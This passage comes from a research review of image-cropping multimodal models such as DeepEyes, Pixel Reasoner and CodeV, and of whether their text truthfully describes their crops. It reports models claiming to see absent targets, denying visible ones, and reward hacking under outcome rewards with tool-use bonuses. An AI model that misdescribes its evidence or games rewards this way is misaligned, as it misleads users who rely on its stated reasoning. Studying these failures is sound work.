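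Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning with outcome-only rewards, which they take to be common to these models, causes both kinds of failure. A common cause could explain why every model they sorted had a substantial share of "calling without looking", from 34.6 per cent for Mini-o3 to 72.8 per cent for DeepEyes. It can't explain why DeepEyes's share is more than twice Mini-o3's. That gap must come from some difference in the details of the rewards, the training questions, the cold-start examples or the number of calls that training encouraged. The models differ in several of these respects at once, and Wang and colleagues tested finished models without training any of their own, so their audit can't separate the effects of these differences.

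## Whether the text describes the images truthfully

A crop that has no effect on the answer can still mislead a user if the text next to it describes something it doesn't show. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues ran DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV on V\* three times. In each rollout, they replaced the first image that the tool returned with either a crop centred on the annotated target or an image without the target (a random crop, a plain grey image or a plain black one). The model then generated its next stretch of text, and they used a judge model to check whether that text described the target as visible.

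The table gives the results as percentages. Accuracy covers only the target crops and the random crops.

| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target: random crop | Grey image | Black image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 55.2 |

(The introduction to the paper gives 98.8 per cent for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner together, but the results put Pixel Reasoner at 56.9 per cent for random crops.)

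Either error rate is misleading on its own. A program that printed "I can see the target" after every crop would never deny a visible target, and DeepEyes behaves much like that. CodeV behaves much like a program that always prints the opposite, which would never claim to see an absent target. If Zhao and colleagues had used only images without the target, CodeV would have looked almost perfectly truthful.

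We can also use the table to estimate how much a user learns from each model's statements, assuming that half of all crops show the target. DeepEyes's claims that the target is present are right about half the time, so the user learns nothing from them. Pixel Reasoner's claims are right about 63 per cent of the time, and its denials, which are much rarer, are right about 95 per cent of the time. CodeV's claims are rare and right about 95 per cent of the time, but its denials are right only slightly more than half the time.

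Human annotators also labelled what the models did when the first image did not contain the target. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner always carried on as if the target were there when the image was blank (grey or black). When it showed a wrong region, DeepEyes did so in 90.9 per cent of cases and Pixel Reasoner in 85.3 per cent. DeepEyes never zoomed again. CodeV zoomed again in 76.2 per cent of cases with a wrong region and 92.1 per cent with a blank image. These retries are poor evidence that CodeV had noticed anything wrong, because it usually denied the target was there even when the crop contained it.

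### The models' own crops

Replacing crops tests whether a model's text responds to the presence of the target. In practice, how often a user would read a false statement also depends on how accurately the model places its crops, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own first crop. They counted a crop as showing the target if it covered at least 90 per cent of an annotated box and as missing it if it covered less than 10 per cent, and excluded those in between.

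| Model | Crops that show the target | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 72 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 73.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 52 | 2.8 | 91.9 | 54.6 |
| CodeV | 79 | 84.1 | 10.7 | 31.6 |

The first column of figures can be calculated from the other three. DeepEyes looks so much better here because it habitually claims to see the target, and its crops usually do contain it. A program that always claimed to see the target would have scored 72 per cent on the same crops. CodeV aims its crops best of the three but describes them least accurately, making a false statement about more than two thirds of its first crops.

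Pixel Reasoner's rate of false claims is 56.9 per cent for random crops but over 90 per cent for its own crops that miss the target and for blank images. Its own misses may often show something that resembles the target, and they probably occur on harder questions. Neither point explains the rate for blank images, which are black and resemble nothing. The model's cold-start data may partly explain the difference. It included many examples of recovering from a crop of the wrong part of the picture, which could have taught the model to reject an unrelated part of the scene but not a blank image.

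### Answers stated before the crop

One possible cause of false claims is that the model stated an answer before the tool call. If it has already written that the cart is green, "the crop confirms that the cart is green" is a natural continuation, whatever the crop shows.

Zhao and colleagues had the judge check how often the text before the first tool call stated or clearly implied an answer on V\*. It did so on 88.0 per cent of questions for DeepEyes, compared with 21.8 per cent for Pixel Reasoner and 8.2 per cent for CodeV. When DeepEyes gave an early answer, its final answer matched it 95.2 per cent of the time.

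Early commitment could therefore explain most of DeepEyes's false claims, but it can't explain most of Pixel Reasoner's. Pixel Reasoner doesn't always use its tool, which complicates the calculation. The paper's main text reports tool use above 94 per cent for all three models, but the appendix reports 75.9 per cent for Pixel Reasoner on V\*, 51.8 per cent on the 4K version of HR-Bench and 41.4 per cent on the 8K version. Even if every early answer came from a rollout with a tool call, rollouts with early answers would make up at most 29 per cent of those in the audit. About half of the false claims about random crops, and more than two thirds of those about blank images, must have come from rollouts without an early answer.

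The explanation also fails for CodeV. CodeV rarely gives early answers, and those should lead to false confirmations, but its typical error is a false denial.

The explanation for DeepEyes also has a problem. The model gave no early answer on 12 per cent of questions but avoided a false claim on only 1.2 per cent of random crops, so at least nine tenths of the rollouts without an early answer must also have contained a false claim. The model may have settled on an answer in those cases without stating it. But the error clearly doesn't require an early answer in the text, and Zhao and colleagues present it only as a possible reason.

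They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model generates a new one. While writing its response to the first crop, DeepEyes gave the crop 0.7 per cent of its attention, CodeV gave it 1.1 per cent and Pixel Reasoner 6.0 per cent. The low figure for DeepEyes is consistent with the model barely using the crop. But this is fairly weak evidence, because Pixel Reasoner still reported objects in black images despite its much higher figure. DeepEyes also requests much smaller crops, which may leave fewer tokens to attend to.

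### Whether the crops support the answer

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the crops with the answer, leaving out the text in between. For their reliability score, the judge receives the question, the crops with their coordinates, and the model's answer. It must reply "Yes" only if the crops support every claim in the answer without outside knowledge. The sufficiency score is the share of rollouts in which the judge itself answers correctly from the crops and coordinates, with "I don't know" as an option. Both scores cover only rollouts with a tool call. These are the percentages on V\*, which they also split into questions about an object's attributes and questions about spatial relations.

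| Score | Questions | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | All | 50.00 | 26.23 |
| Reliability | Attribute | 75.73 | 35.13 |
| Reliability | Spatial | 10.45 | 12.50 |
| Sufficiency | All | 59.41 | 40.98 |
| Sufficiency | Attribute | 85.44 | 45.04 |
| Sufficiency | Spatial | 19.40 | 34.72 |

DeepEyes has mediocre overall scores, but its results differ by question type. Its crops are enough to answer most attribute questions but very few spatial ones. Liu and colleagues point to the size of the crops, which on V\* cover about 0.7 per cent of the picture, compared with about 10 per cent for Pixel Reasoner. Crops that small will rarely include both of the objects in a spatial question. DeepEyes still answered 87 per cent of the spatial questions correctly, presumably from the full photograph, which is a sensible way to answer them. Many of its low scores therefore don't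 imply that the rollout contains a false statement.

Both scores are lower on larger images. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, DeepEyes scored 24.45 for reliability and 25.84 for sufficiency, and Pixel Reasoner scored 21.87 and 33.97.

A simpler way to check a crop is to see where it falls, which doesn't require a judge model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViEBench, a benchmark for this with 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution pictures of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Half the questions test perception alone, and half also need background knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Annotators drew a box around the smallest region needed to answer each question. On average, the box covers 0.32 per cent of the picture for perception questions and 0.63 per cent for reasoning questions.

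With $B$ for the crop and $B^*$ for the annotated box, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoA} = \max\left(\frac{|B \cap B^*|}{|B^*|},\ \frac{|B \cap B^*|}{|B|}\right),$$

where the bars denote area. A crop counts as well placed if the score is above 0.5. Crossing this with the correctness of the answer gives four outcomes. Each cell shows the percentage for perception questions and then for reasoning questions.

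| Model | Correct, well placed | Correct, misplaced | Wrong, well placed | Wrong, misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 41 / 27 | 38 / 33 | 3 / 13 | 18 / 27 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 54 / 40 | 24 / 23 | 12 / 23 | 11 / 15 |
| Mini-o3 | 65 / 47 | 8 / 11 | 10 / 28 | 17 / 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 / 57 | 9 / 15 | 7 / 10 | 17 / 18 |

About half of DeepEyes's correct answers came with a misplaced crop, compared with about one in nine of Mini-o3's on perception questions and one in five on reasoning questions. Thyme's shares were even higher than DeepEyes's, at 44 and 57 per cent, but it called the tool on only 16 and 7 per cent of questions. Its shares match 7 of 16 rollouts and 4 of 7, so the shares seem to count only rollouts with a tool call, and Thyme has too few of these for its figures to be reliable.

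The score is generous because it takes the larger of two ratios. A crop of the entire picture gets the full score because it contains the box, and so does a tiny crop inside the box that shows only a small part of the evidence. A crop counted as misplaced has therefore missed the box badly, but one counted as well placed may still not be useful.

Li and colleagues wanted questions that force a model to zoom, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 74 per cent of the perception questions and 58 per cent of the reasoning questions without a tool. DeepEyes, which started from that model, scored 79 and 60 per cent with a tool. Many of its correct answers may therefore not have depended on the crop.

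ViEBench doesn't score the text, but one of its examples shows that a model can crop the right area and still describe it wrongly. Pixel Reasoner cropped exactly the right child, then described the child as sitting when the child was standing. This error would also pass Zhao and colleagues' test, which only checks whether the text is right about the target's presence.

### Checking each sentence

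Testing every visual statement requires a broader method. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, split a model's reasoning into sentences and used Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. The judge first describes the image, then labels each sentence as perception (a statement about what the image shows) or reasoning (an inference from it). It marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful perception rate is

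$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}.$$

They applied this to four models that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reason in text only, so the judge compared the sentences with the original image. ThinkLite-VL, which was trained with GRPO on mathematical problems, was tested on three benchmarks of visual perception. Its rate was 13.4 per cent on the perception questions of MMEvalPro, 22.0 per cent on HallusionBench and 8.4 per cent on MMVP. The other three had rates between 6.9 and 11.8 per cent on MMVP.

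ThinkLite-VL had its lowest rate of false sentences on MMVP, the benchmark where its accuracy was also lowest, at 35.0 per cent. A model can describe a picture correctly and then reason badly, or describe it incorrectly and still pick the right option, so accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the text.

These results show that false visual statements also occur in models that never learned to crop. The rates are much lower than 98.8 per cent, but the two figures measure very different things. Zhao and colleagues provoked the error by removing the target and checked one statement per rollout. Uppaal and colleagues did not alter the image and averaged over all perception sentences, most of which describe things that are easy to see. DeepEyes could do quite well on a sentence-level test with its own crops, because they usually contain the target.

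Uppaal and colleagues also tried to repair the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the first false sentence, and the original model regenerated it with an instruction to correct its description of the image. On MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's rate of false sentences fell from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent. For another model, OpenVLThinker, the rate fell from 11.8 to 2.3 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 50.7 to 47.7 per cent. The drop in false sentences may be somewhat overstated, because the model that flagged the errors and the model that scored the result are closely related and may miss the same errors.

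### How far to trust the judges

Most of these figures depend on a judge model, and judges seem to be much better at reading text than at looking at images. For Zhao and colleagues, four annotators checked 672 samples without knowing which model or type of image they were seeing. On replaced images, where the judge only had to decide what the text claimed, it agreed with the annotators in 95.6 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. When the judge had to decide whether a model's own crop showed the target, kappa was only 0.44. The annotators found this harder too, and disagreed with one another only about the models' own crops, where the target may be only partly in view.

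The judge in *Journey Before Destination* has the same weakness. On 300 examples, its counts correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.93 for perception sentences and 0.69 for unfaithful ones. Even the 0.69 may overstate their agreement, because a judge and a human who each marked one sentence as unfaithful had matching counts even if they marked different sentences.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports similar trouble with a judge that checks whether the image supports a model's explanation. Compared with the majority vote of human annotators, the judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported explanations) of 80.1 per cent and a kappa of 0.418. The explanations often concerned mood and symbolism, which are harder to check than whether an object is present.

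Liu and colleagues' scores contain a small inconsistency of this kind. Pixel Reasoner's percentages on spatial questions correspond to 72 rollouts, of which 25 had sufficient crops and 12 had wrong answers, so at least 13 had both sufficient crops and a correct answer. The judge should have accepted all of those as reliable, but it accepted only 9 rollouts in total. Either it guessed some of the answers in the sufficiency test or it was too strict in the reliability test.

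The finding that DeepEyes makes false claims is the most secure of these, because the experimenters knew what each image showed and the judge only had to read the text. If anything, the judge was slightly lenient, since on the samples that humans also labelled, it put the rate of false claims at 96.2 per cent for DeepEyes and 73.1 per cent for Pixel Reasoner, while the humans put it at 100 and 80.8 per cent.

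### Why the tests disagree

Suppose the model in the beach example had written "This crop shows only a windbreak, but the bucket in the full photograph looks red" and then answered "red". This rollout is honest and would pass the target-recognition test, but it would fail on reliability and sufficiency, and ViEBench would count it as a correct answer with a misplaced crop. It would also do badly in an intervention experiment, because replacing the windbreak with noise would probably not change the answer. Entirely truthful text can therefore score low on any of these tests except target recognition.

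DeepEyes shows nearly the opposite pattern on attribute questions. Its crops are usually sufficient, and its statements that the target is visible are usually true. But it makes the same statement when the target is missing, and Wang and colleagues found that random crops hardly changed its accuracy. Someone reading its successful rollouts would see relevant crops with correct descriptions and couldn't tell that the descriptions didn't depend on the crops.

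CodeV's crops usually show the target, but its text usually states that they don't, so it would score well on crop location and poorly on the accuracy of its text. Whether a wrong crop or a wrong description matters more depends on the user. Someone who opens the crops can disregard CodeV's text, but someone who reads only the text is better served by DeepEyes, provided it crops the right place.

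## The case that the rewards cause unfaithful reasoning

Several of the groups that documented these errors blame the rewards. They argue that training can't teach a model to use a crop properly if nothing in the reward depends on what the crop shows. They disagree on whether the reward encourages useless crops or only fails to discourage them.

### Two explanations based on the reward

Liu and colleagues argue that the rewards for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner encourage visual steps whether or not those steps are correct or sufficient. A model can therefore earn a full score by inserting crops unrelated to the question and working out the answer from its text. They call this hacking the reward, meaning that the model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. They expect it mostly on easy questions, where a crop adds little, and early in training, when the model is still bad at visual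 reasoning. They think the model learns in this early phase to rely on its stronger textual reasoning and keeps ignoring the crops afterward.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that an outcome reward gives the same score to two rollouts that reach the right answer, even if one relied on what its crop showed and the other would have reached that answer regardless of its crop. The reward therefore does not favour using the crop. They also argue that rewarding tool calls strengthens the shortcut in which making a call shifts the answer whatever the call returns, and that the model can keep cropping after it is already confident because nothing penalises redundant or harmful steps in a rollout that ends correctly. They call the whole account the "RL-trap hypothesis", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

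The claim about redundant steps fits DeepEyes badly. Its reward doesn't penalise extra calls, yet nearly all of its rollouts on V\* contained only one call, and none fell into the "looking without planning" group. The lack of a penalty evidently isn't enough to produce long searches.

In *CodeV*, the paper that introduced the model of that name, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine the two explanations and add a third problem, sparse rewards. Early attempts at hard questions often earn nothing, which they think discourages partly correct tool use, while bonuses meant to fix this encourage pointless operations. The point about sparse rewards is only partly right under GRPO, which discourages a good crop only when its own rollout fails and others in the group succeed. If every rollout in the group fails, every advantage is zero and training discourages nothing.

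### The argument in steps

The reward-based explanations share a core argument:

1. The reward depends only on the answer and the form of the output.
2. Rollouts that use their crops and rollouts that don't therefore get the same score when their answers are correct.
3. The model can reach the correct answer without the crop.
4. So training does not select for using the crop.

The opening premise about what the reward depends on is roughly true of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, whose rewards also count tool calls but have no term for what a crop shows. It is false of CodeV. During its training, a judge model scored whether each tool output gave any useful evidence for answering the question, and the average score was part of the reward. When Zhao and colleagues tested CodeV, it still usually denied seeing a visible target, which they cite as a sign that supervising where a model crops may not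 solve the problem.

CodeV is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Hou and colleagues gave its judge only the question and the tool's output, not the model's text. They had found in early experiments that judging the model's code and thoughts was brittle and expensive. The reward therefore favoured relevant crops, but favoured correct descriptions only insofar as they led to correct answers. Of the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, CodeV placed its crops best but described them worst, as we would expect if training reliably improves only what is rewarded.

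If no term in the reward depends on the crop, a rollout that uses its crop earns the same reward as an otherwise equivalent one that ignores it. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) makes the same observation about models trained to locate items on computer screens, where a reward for correct answers is the same for successful rollouts that inspected the image well and those that inspected it badly.

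*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer just before an individual tool call and again after reasoning about the result, then compares the two answers. The table adds the effect of an outcome reward on the call, assuming that the group contains both right and wrong answers and that the later answer is the final one.

| Answer before the call | Answer after it | Type of call | Effect of an outcome reward |
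|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful | Reinforces the call |
| Right | Right | Redundant | Reinforces the call |
| Right | Wrong | Misleading | Discourages the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | Failed | Discourages the call |

The outcome reward treats useful and redundant calls the same, but it also discourages misleading calls, so it is partly sensitive to what crops do. When a crop turns a right answer into a wrong one, though, the reward also penalises the earlier text that had the answer right. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a crop that contains all the necessary evidence is penalised because the model reasons badly afterwards.

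Hou and colleagues took the V\* questions that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner answered correctly and had GPT-4o check whether any crop contained a target object. It found one for 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel Reasoner's. This test is lenient, since one object is enough even if the question is about two. If rollouts during training were similar, around half of those that earned the outcome reward had no relevant crop. The figures are only a rough guide to what training reinforced, though, because V\* is a test set and the models were tested after training.

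All six models in Wang and colleagues' audit answered at least 80 per cent of V\* questions correctly without a tool, but only between 29.7 and 43.7 per cent of VisualProbe questions. The premise that the model can do without the crop therefore holds for some questions and not for others, and the questions that matter here are the ones used in training.

Liu and colleagues describe the alternative route as textual reasoning, but DeepEyes did too well with altered text for textual reasoning alone to explain its answers. The answers more likely came from the original photograph.

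*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) argues that training can strengthen strategies that don't need an image if those strategies are enough to earn the reward. A model that learns them hasn't failed, because nothing in training required it to look at the image. The paper also distinguishes needing an image from needing to find the right place in it. If a question gives the target's location, the model must still read the answer from the image but doesn't have to search for the target. Similarly, a model may need a photograph to answer a question without needing an enlarged crop of it.

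### Why the conclusion is too strong

The premises don't quite lead to the conclusion that training fails to select for use. The tie applies only to correct rollouts, whereas training also depends on how often each kind of rollout is correct. Let $p_{\mathrm{use}}$ be the share of correct answers among the rollouts in a group that use their crops, and $p_{\mathrm{not}}$ the share among those that don't. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, their average advantages differ by

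$$\bar{A}_{\mathrm{use}} - \bar{A}_{\mathrm{not}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{use}} - p_{\mathrm{not}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If using the crop makes a right answer more likely, training favours it, even though no term in the reward mentions crops. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that group sampling "implicitly attributes credit" to the tool calls that made the difference.

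This kind of selection can only work if the rollouts in a group crop different places. *Learning Where to Look* measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities on V\*. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over possible tokens. It averaged 0.522 for crop coordinates, 0.229 for ordinary reasoning text and 0.006 for the answer, so sampled crops probably vary a fair amount.

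The argument supports the narrower conclusion that training doesn't select for using the crop on questions where doing so makes a correct answer no more likely. The explanation therefore depends on the training questions as much as on the reward.

It is hard to tell how strong the indirect selection is in practice. *Learning Where to Look* compares Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained in the manner of DeepEyes. Accuracy on V\* rose from 87.96 to 90.05 per cent, but the share of errors in which the model had looked in the wrong place also rose, from about 74 to 79 per cent. The paper concludes that outcome rewards leave the problem of finding the evidence largely unsolved. But V\* has only 191 questions, so these shares are 17 of 23 errors before training and 15 of 19 after. Training removed two errors caused by looking in the wrong place and two caused by bad reasoning, which is far too few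 to show that it helps more with one than the other.

Equal scores are also less neutral than they sound. Consider a simplified model that chooses between behaviours $a$ and $b$ with softmax probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. Both earn the same reward $r$, which is above the average reward $\bar{r}$. An expected policy-gradient step then changes the balance between them in proportion to

$$(p_a - p_b)(r - \bar{r}).$$

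The more common behaviour becomes even more common, so a model that starts out cropping carelessly could become more careless without getting any extra reward for it. Real networks are more complicated because training on one behaviour also affects others, but the calculation suggests that the model's initial behaviour matters a lot when the reward doesn't distinguish good crops from bad ones.

### A worked example with eight rollouts

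In a hypothetical example, a model produces eight well-formed rollouts for the beach question. Three crop the bucket and use the crop to answer correctly. Three crop the windbreak and also answer correctly. Two answer wrongly. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

In a second group, three rollouts crop the windbreak and answer correctly, three answer correctly without calling the tool, and two answer wrongly. This time the reward includes a bonus of 0.5 for correct rollouts that call the tool. The mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.583.

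| Group | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3 correct, useful crop | 1 | +0.577 |
| No bonus | 3 correct, irrelevant crop | 1 | +0.577 |
| No bonus | 2 wrong | 0 | −1.732 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 3 correct, irrelevant crop | 1.5 | +0.97 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 3 correct, no call | 1 | +0.11 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 2 wrong | 0 | −1.61 |

Without the bonus, training reinforces the windbreak crops exactly as much as the bucket crops, which explains why useless crops can persist but not why they would spread. With the bonus, a rollout with a useless crop gets about nine times the advantage of an honest direct answer. The bonus can therefore explain why useless crops spread to questions that the model could have answered without them.

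But the bonus doesn't favour bad crops over good ones. If we add it to the group without a bonus, the rewards of all six correct rollouts rise to 1.5, and normalisation gives the same advantages, +0.577 and −1.732. The bonus increases good and bad tool use alike until every correct rollout calls the tool, and then has no further effect.

A bonus can even sustain calls that make the answers worse. Suppose four rollouts call the tool and two of them are right, while four answer directly and three of those are right. With an outcome reward alone, the average advantage is about −0.26 for the callers and +0.26 for the others, so tool use declines. A bonus of 0.5 for correct callers exactly cancels the difference, and a larger one increases tool use even though the calls lower accuracy. This is useful if the model uses the tool badly at first but improves with practice, as Su and colleagues hoped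 when they designed Pixel Reasoner's bonus. If the model never improves, it keeps making harmful calls.

### False descriptions need a further cause

Neither the tie nor the bonus explains why a model would describe a windbreak as a bucket. Suppose one of the correct rollouts contains the sentence "The enlarged view shows a red bucket" and another contains "This crop misses the bucket, but it looks red in the full photograph". Both rollouts make the same tool call and give the same answer, so both sentences get the same advantage, and the false one is neither penalised nor favoured over the true one.

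Something else, possibly habit, has to make the false sentence more common in the first place. DeepEyes's own crops usually do show the target, so "I can see it" is a good default, and a reward that ignores the text gives the model little reason to learn the exceptions. But this explanation can't hold for every model, because CodeV's crops showed the target even more often and CodeV usually wrote that it couldn't see it.

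Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that the rewards aren't enough to cause false descriptions. They trained a model, FaithTwI, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with several variants. The full method rewards correct answers and correct format. On questions the model already answers reliably, it also rewards correct answers without the tool. None of these rewards scores a crop or its description. The table shows how often each variant made a mistake about the target on V\* when the researchers replaced its first crop.

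| Variant | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| Answer and format rewards only, no adaptive question selection | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 |
| Full method without a cold start | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 |

The variant with only answer and format rewards meets the argument's first premise, yet it described 91.9 per cent of the crops correctly. It was still using the crop tool at the end of training, in 98.3 per cent of rollouts. The full method and the version without a cold start used the same reward formula, but the full method made false claims at a rate of 2.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for the other version. The difference must come from the cold start, which used just 1,000 examples, including some in which the first crop misses the target and the model recovers.

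This is strong evidence against the view that rewards for answers and format inevitably produce false descriptions, but it is compatible with the view that such rewards do nothing to correct them. A model that gives truthful descriptions before training can continue to do so, while one that doesn't can learn to claim a target every time. The test measures whether descriptions are true and provides little evidence about whether they causally affect the answer.

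### What should happen if the reward changes

Removing the tool-use bonus should have different effects under each explanation. If Liu and colleagues are right that models insert useless crops because they are rewarded for it, those crops should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining calls should be useful. If the tie described by Wang and colleagues is the main problem, removing the bonus should weaken the shortcut from call to answer, but unused crops should remain common among the remaining calls. Researchers would need to measure the share of calls whose crops affect the answer, because the number of calls alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

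Training without a bonus may leave no tool calls to measure. Tool use collapsed in the versions of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner trained this way, though *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports runs in which useful calls survived under a reward for correct answers alone. Equal rewards for calling and not calling wouldn't predict a collapse, but we should expect one if calls at first lower the chance of a right answer, as in the example with four callers. The collapse suggests that outcome rewards do reflect whether tool use helps, but that they discourage it before the model has learned to do it well.

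Scoring the intermediate steps should help on either account, but the details of the score matter. If each rollout that cropped the bucket in the group without a bonus receives an extra reward of 0.5, the advantages become +0.97 for the bucket crops, +0.11 for the windbreak crops and −1.61 for the wrong answers. Training then reinforces the relevant crops much more strongly, but it still slightly reinforces the irrelevant ones. The extra reward would have to exceed two thirds to give the windbreak crops a negative advantage in this group, while any positive amount is enough in a group where every answer is correct.

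Liu and colleagues expect that rewarding sufficient crops will also strengthen the link between the crops and the answer, because the model gets better at deriving answers from them. The tie argument gives less reason to expect this, because a relevance score can separate a crop of the bucket from a crop of the windbreak, but not a bucket crop that informed the answer from one that the model requested after settling on an answer. To break that tie, the score has to depend on the crop's effect on the answer, and Wang and colleagues suggest using Visual Evidence Gain for this. They would judge any remedy by whether the share of calibrated rollouts grows and the combined share of the two failure groups shrinks, even if accuracy stays the same.

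Feng and colleagues base a training reward on comparing answers before and after a call, which only partly solves this. The method withholds credit from redundant calls and doesn't need a second model as a judge. But the answer after the call reflects the call itself, the returned image and all the text that follows, so the method could still reward the shortcut that Visual Evidence Gain is designed to exclude.

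None of these scores depends directly on whether the text describes the crop accurately. If the rewards improve only what they score, better crops could still come with false descriptions, as they did in CodeV.

### Whether crops should be optional

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, trace the problem further back, to how researchers think about cropping. They argue that treating crops as tools makes them optional, so supervising only the outcome seems natural. They propose instead treating the sequence of crops as the reasoning itself, the visual counterpart of written reasoning steps, and scoring each crop against an annotated region.

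They also think that outcome rewards can discourage a model from looking at the image. Guessing from a plausible association takes little effort, while a search in several steps can go wrong at many points. A model that is still learning may therefore get more reward by guessing, and keep doing so. This is close to the "learning trap" that Su and colleagues described, and it applies only while guessing is the more successful strategy.

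The link between optional tools and outcome rewards is weaker than the paper suggests. A researcher can think a model should crop only when it needs to and still care how well it crops. Feng and colleagues treat tool calls as optional but still score each one, giving no credit when the model already had the answer.

Requiring crops can make a model crop when it doesn't need to. ViRL, the model trained in *From Illusion to Intention*, made 1.04 crops per question on V\*. In their audit, Wang and colleagues object that this kind of process supervision can improve the quality of tool calls but doesn't determine whether a call is needed. They add that many of these questions can be answered directly, so ViRL's crops could be perfectly placed and still have no effect on its answers.

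Whether that matters depends on what the crops are for. A close-up of the bucket helps a user check an answer even if the model didn't need one, but the same crop would be misleading as an account of how the model reached its answer. *From Illusion to Intention* aims for crops that serve both purposes, though scoring their location directly supports only the first.

### A hypothesis without matched training runs

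Wang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis consistent with their observations, not as an established causal claim. To test it, researchers would need training runs that use the same data and starting model and differ in only one respect, such as the reward signal, the availability of the tool or the way credit is divided among steps. Their findings about how the trained models behave don't depend on whether the hypothesis is correct.

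They support the hypothesis by noting that both kinds of failure appear in models with different architectures, data and tool interfaces, which makes outcome-based training a plausible common factor. Another is that all of these models still have access to the original image while they reason.

DeepEyes offers some support for the part of the hypothesis about bonuses. Its reward included a bonus, and a call that returned a random crop raised DeepEyes's preference for the right answer far more than Mini-o3's or Qwen3-VL-8B's. We would expect this if the model had learned from the bonus to associate calling with being right. But these models also differ in many other ways.

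Wang and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues and *From Illusion to Intention* as outside support. Both papers agree that outcome rewards fail to separate useful calls from redundant or misleading ones. But much of that agreement comes from the same reasoning about how rewards work, so it adds less support than an independent test would. The arithmetic showing that the rewards tie is sound, but experiments still need to measure how much unfaithful behaviour disappears when only the reward changes.

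## The case that the training questions cause it

Zhao and colleagues trace unfaithful behaviour to models' training questions. A model that can answer most of its training questions from the full image earns the outcome reward whether or not it reads its crops. On this view, outcome rewards teach a model to read its crops only on questions where it needs them. Training also makes such questions rarer, because the model gets better at answering without crops.

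### What reading the crop is worth

Suppose a model is asked for the colour of the bucket in the beach photograph. It answers correctly 90 per cent of the time when it reads its crop and 88 per cent of the time when it ignores the crop and relies on the full image. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.88. In groups of 16 rollouts, half of each kind, the rollouts that read the crop would produce about one more correct answer than the others in every six groups.

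Now suppose the question is about a word on the bucket that is illegible in the full photograph. The expected reward is still 0.90 for reading the crop, but only 0.30 for ignoring it. The rollouts that read the crop would produce almost five extra correct answers in every group. Reading the crop is worth about 0.06 in advantage on the colour question and 1.22 on the word question, although the reward formula is the same.

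Hard questions also reward the model for detecting when a crop has missed its target. If the crop shows the windbreak, a model that proceeds as if it showed the bucket will probably get the word wrong, while one that detects the mistake can zoom again and read it. Both would probably answer the colour question correctly. But the incentive to write truthful text is weaker, because a model that silently zoomed again would get the same reward as one that first wrote that the crop had missed.

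### False claims during DeepEyes training

Zhao and colleagues retrained DeepEyes to see how the problem develops. They used its released code and official settings, with their own judge model to score the answers. The run started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lasted 80 steps on DeepEyes's 47,000 training questions. Every ten steps, they tested the model without tools and with its crops replaced by ones that did or did not show the target. The table gives the results as percentages.

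| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy, V\* | 71.9 | 83.3 |
| Tool-free accuracy, HR-Bench 4K | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Denied a visible target | 24.6 | 0 |
| Claimed an absent target | 51.7 | 100 |

Before training on any of the questions, the model claimed the target was visible in 75.4 per cent of the crops that showed it and 51.7 per cent of those that didn't. The training questions can therefore explain only the increase in false claims. But the model had some ability to tell the two kinds of crop apart at the start, and by the end of training it claimed the target was visible in every crop.

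The rise in tool-free accuracy fits the explanation. So does the tool's small effect at the end of the run, when it raised scores by 2.2 points on V\* and 1.0 on HR-Bench 8K and lowered them by 2.0 on HR-Bench 4K.

However, two trends in one training run are weak evidence that one caused the other. Zheng and colleagues report that DeepEyes also learned to aim its crops better during training. As its aim improves, the sentence "I can see the target" is true more often, so the model has fewer chances to learn when it is false, and this could happen on hard questions too.

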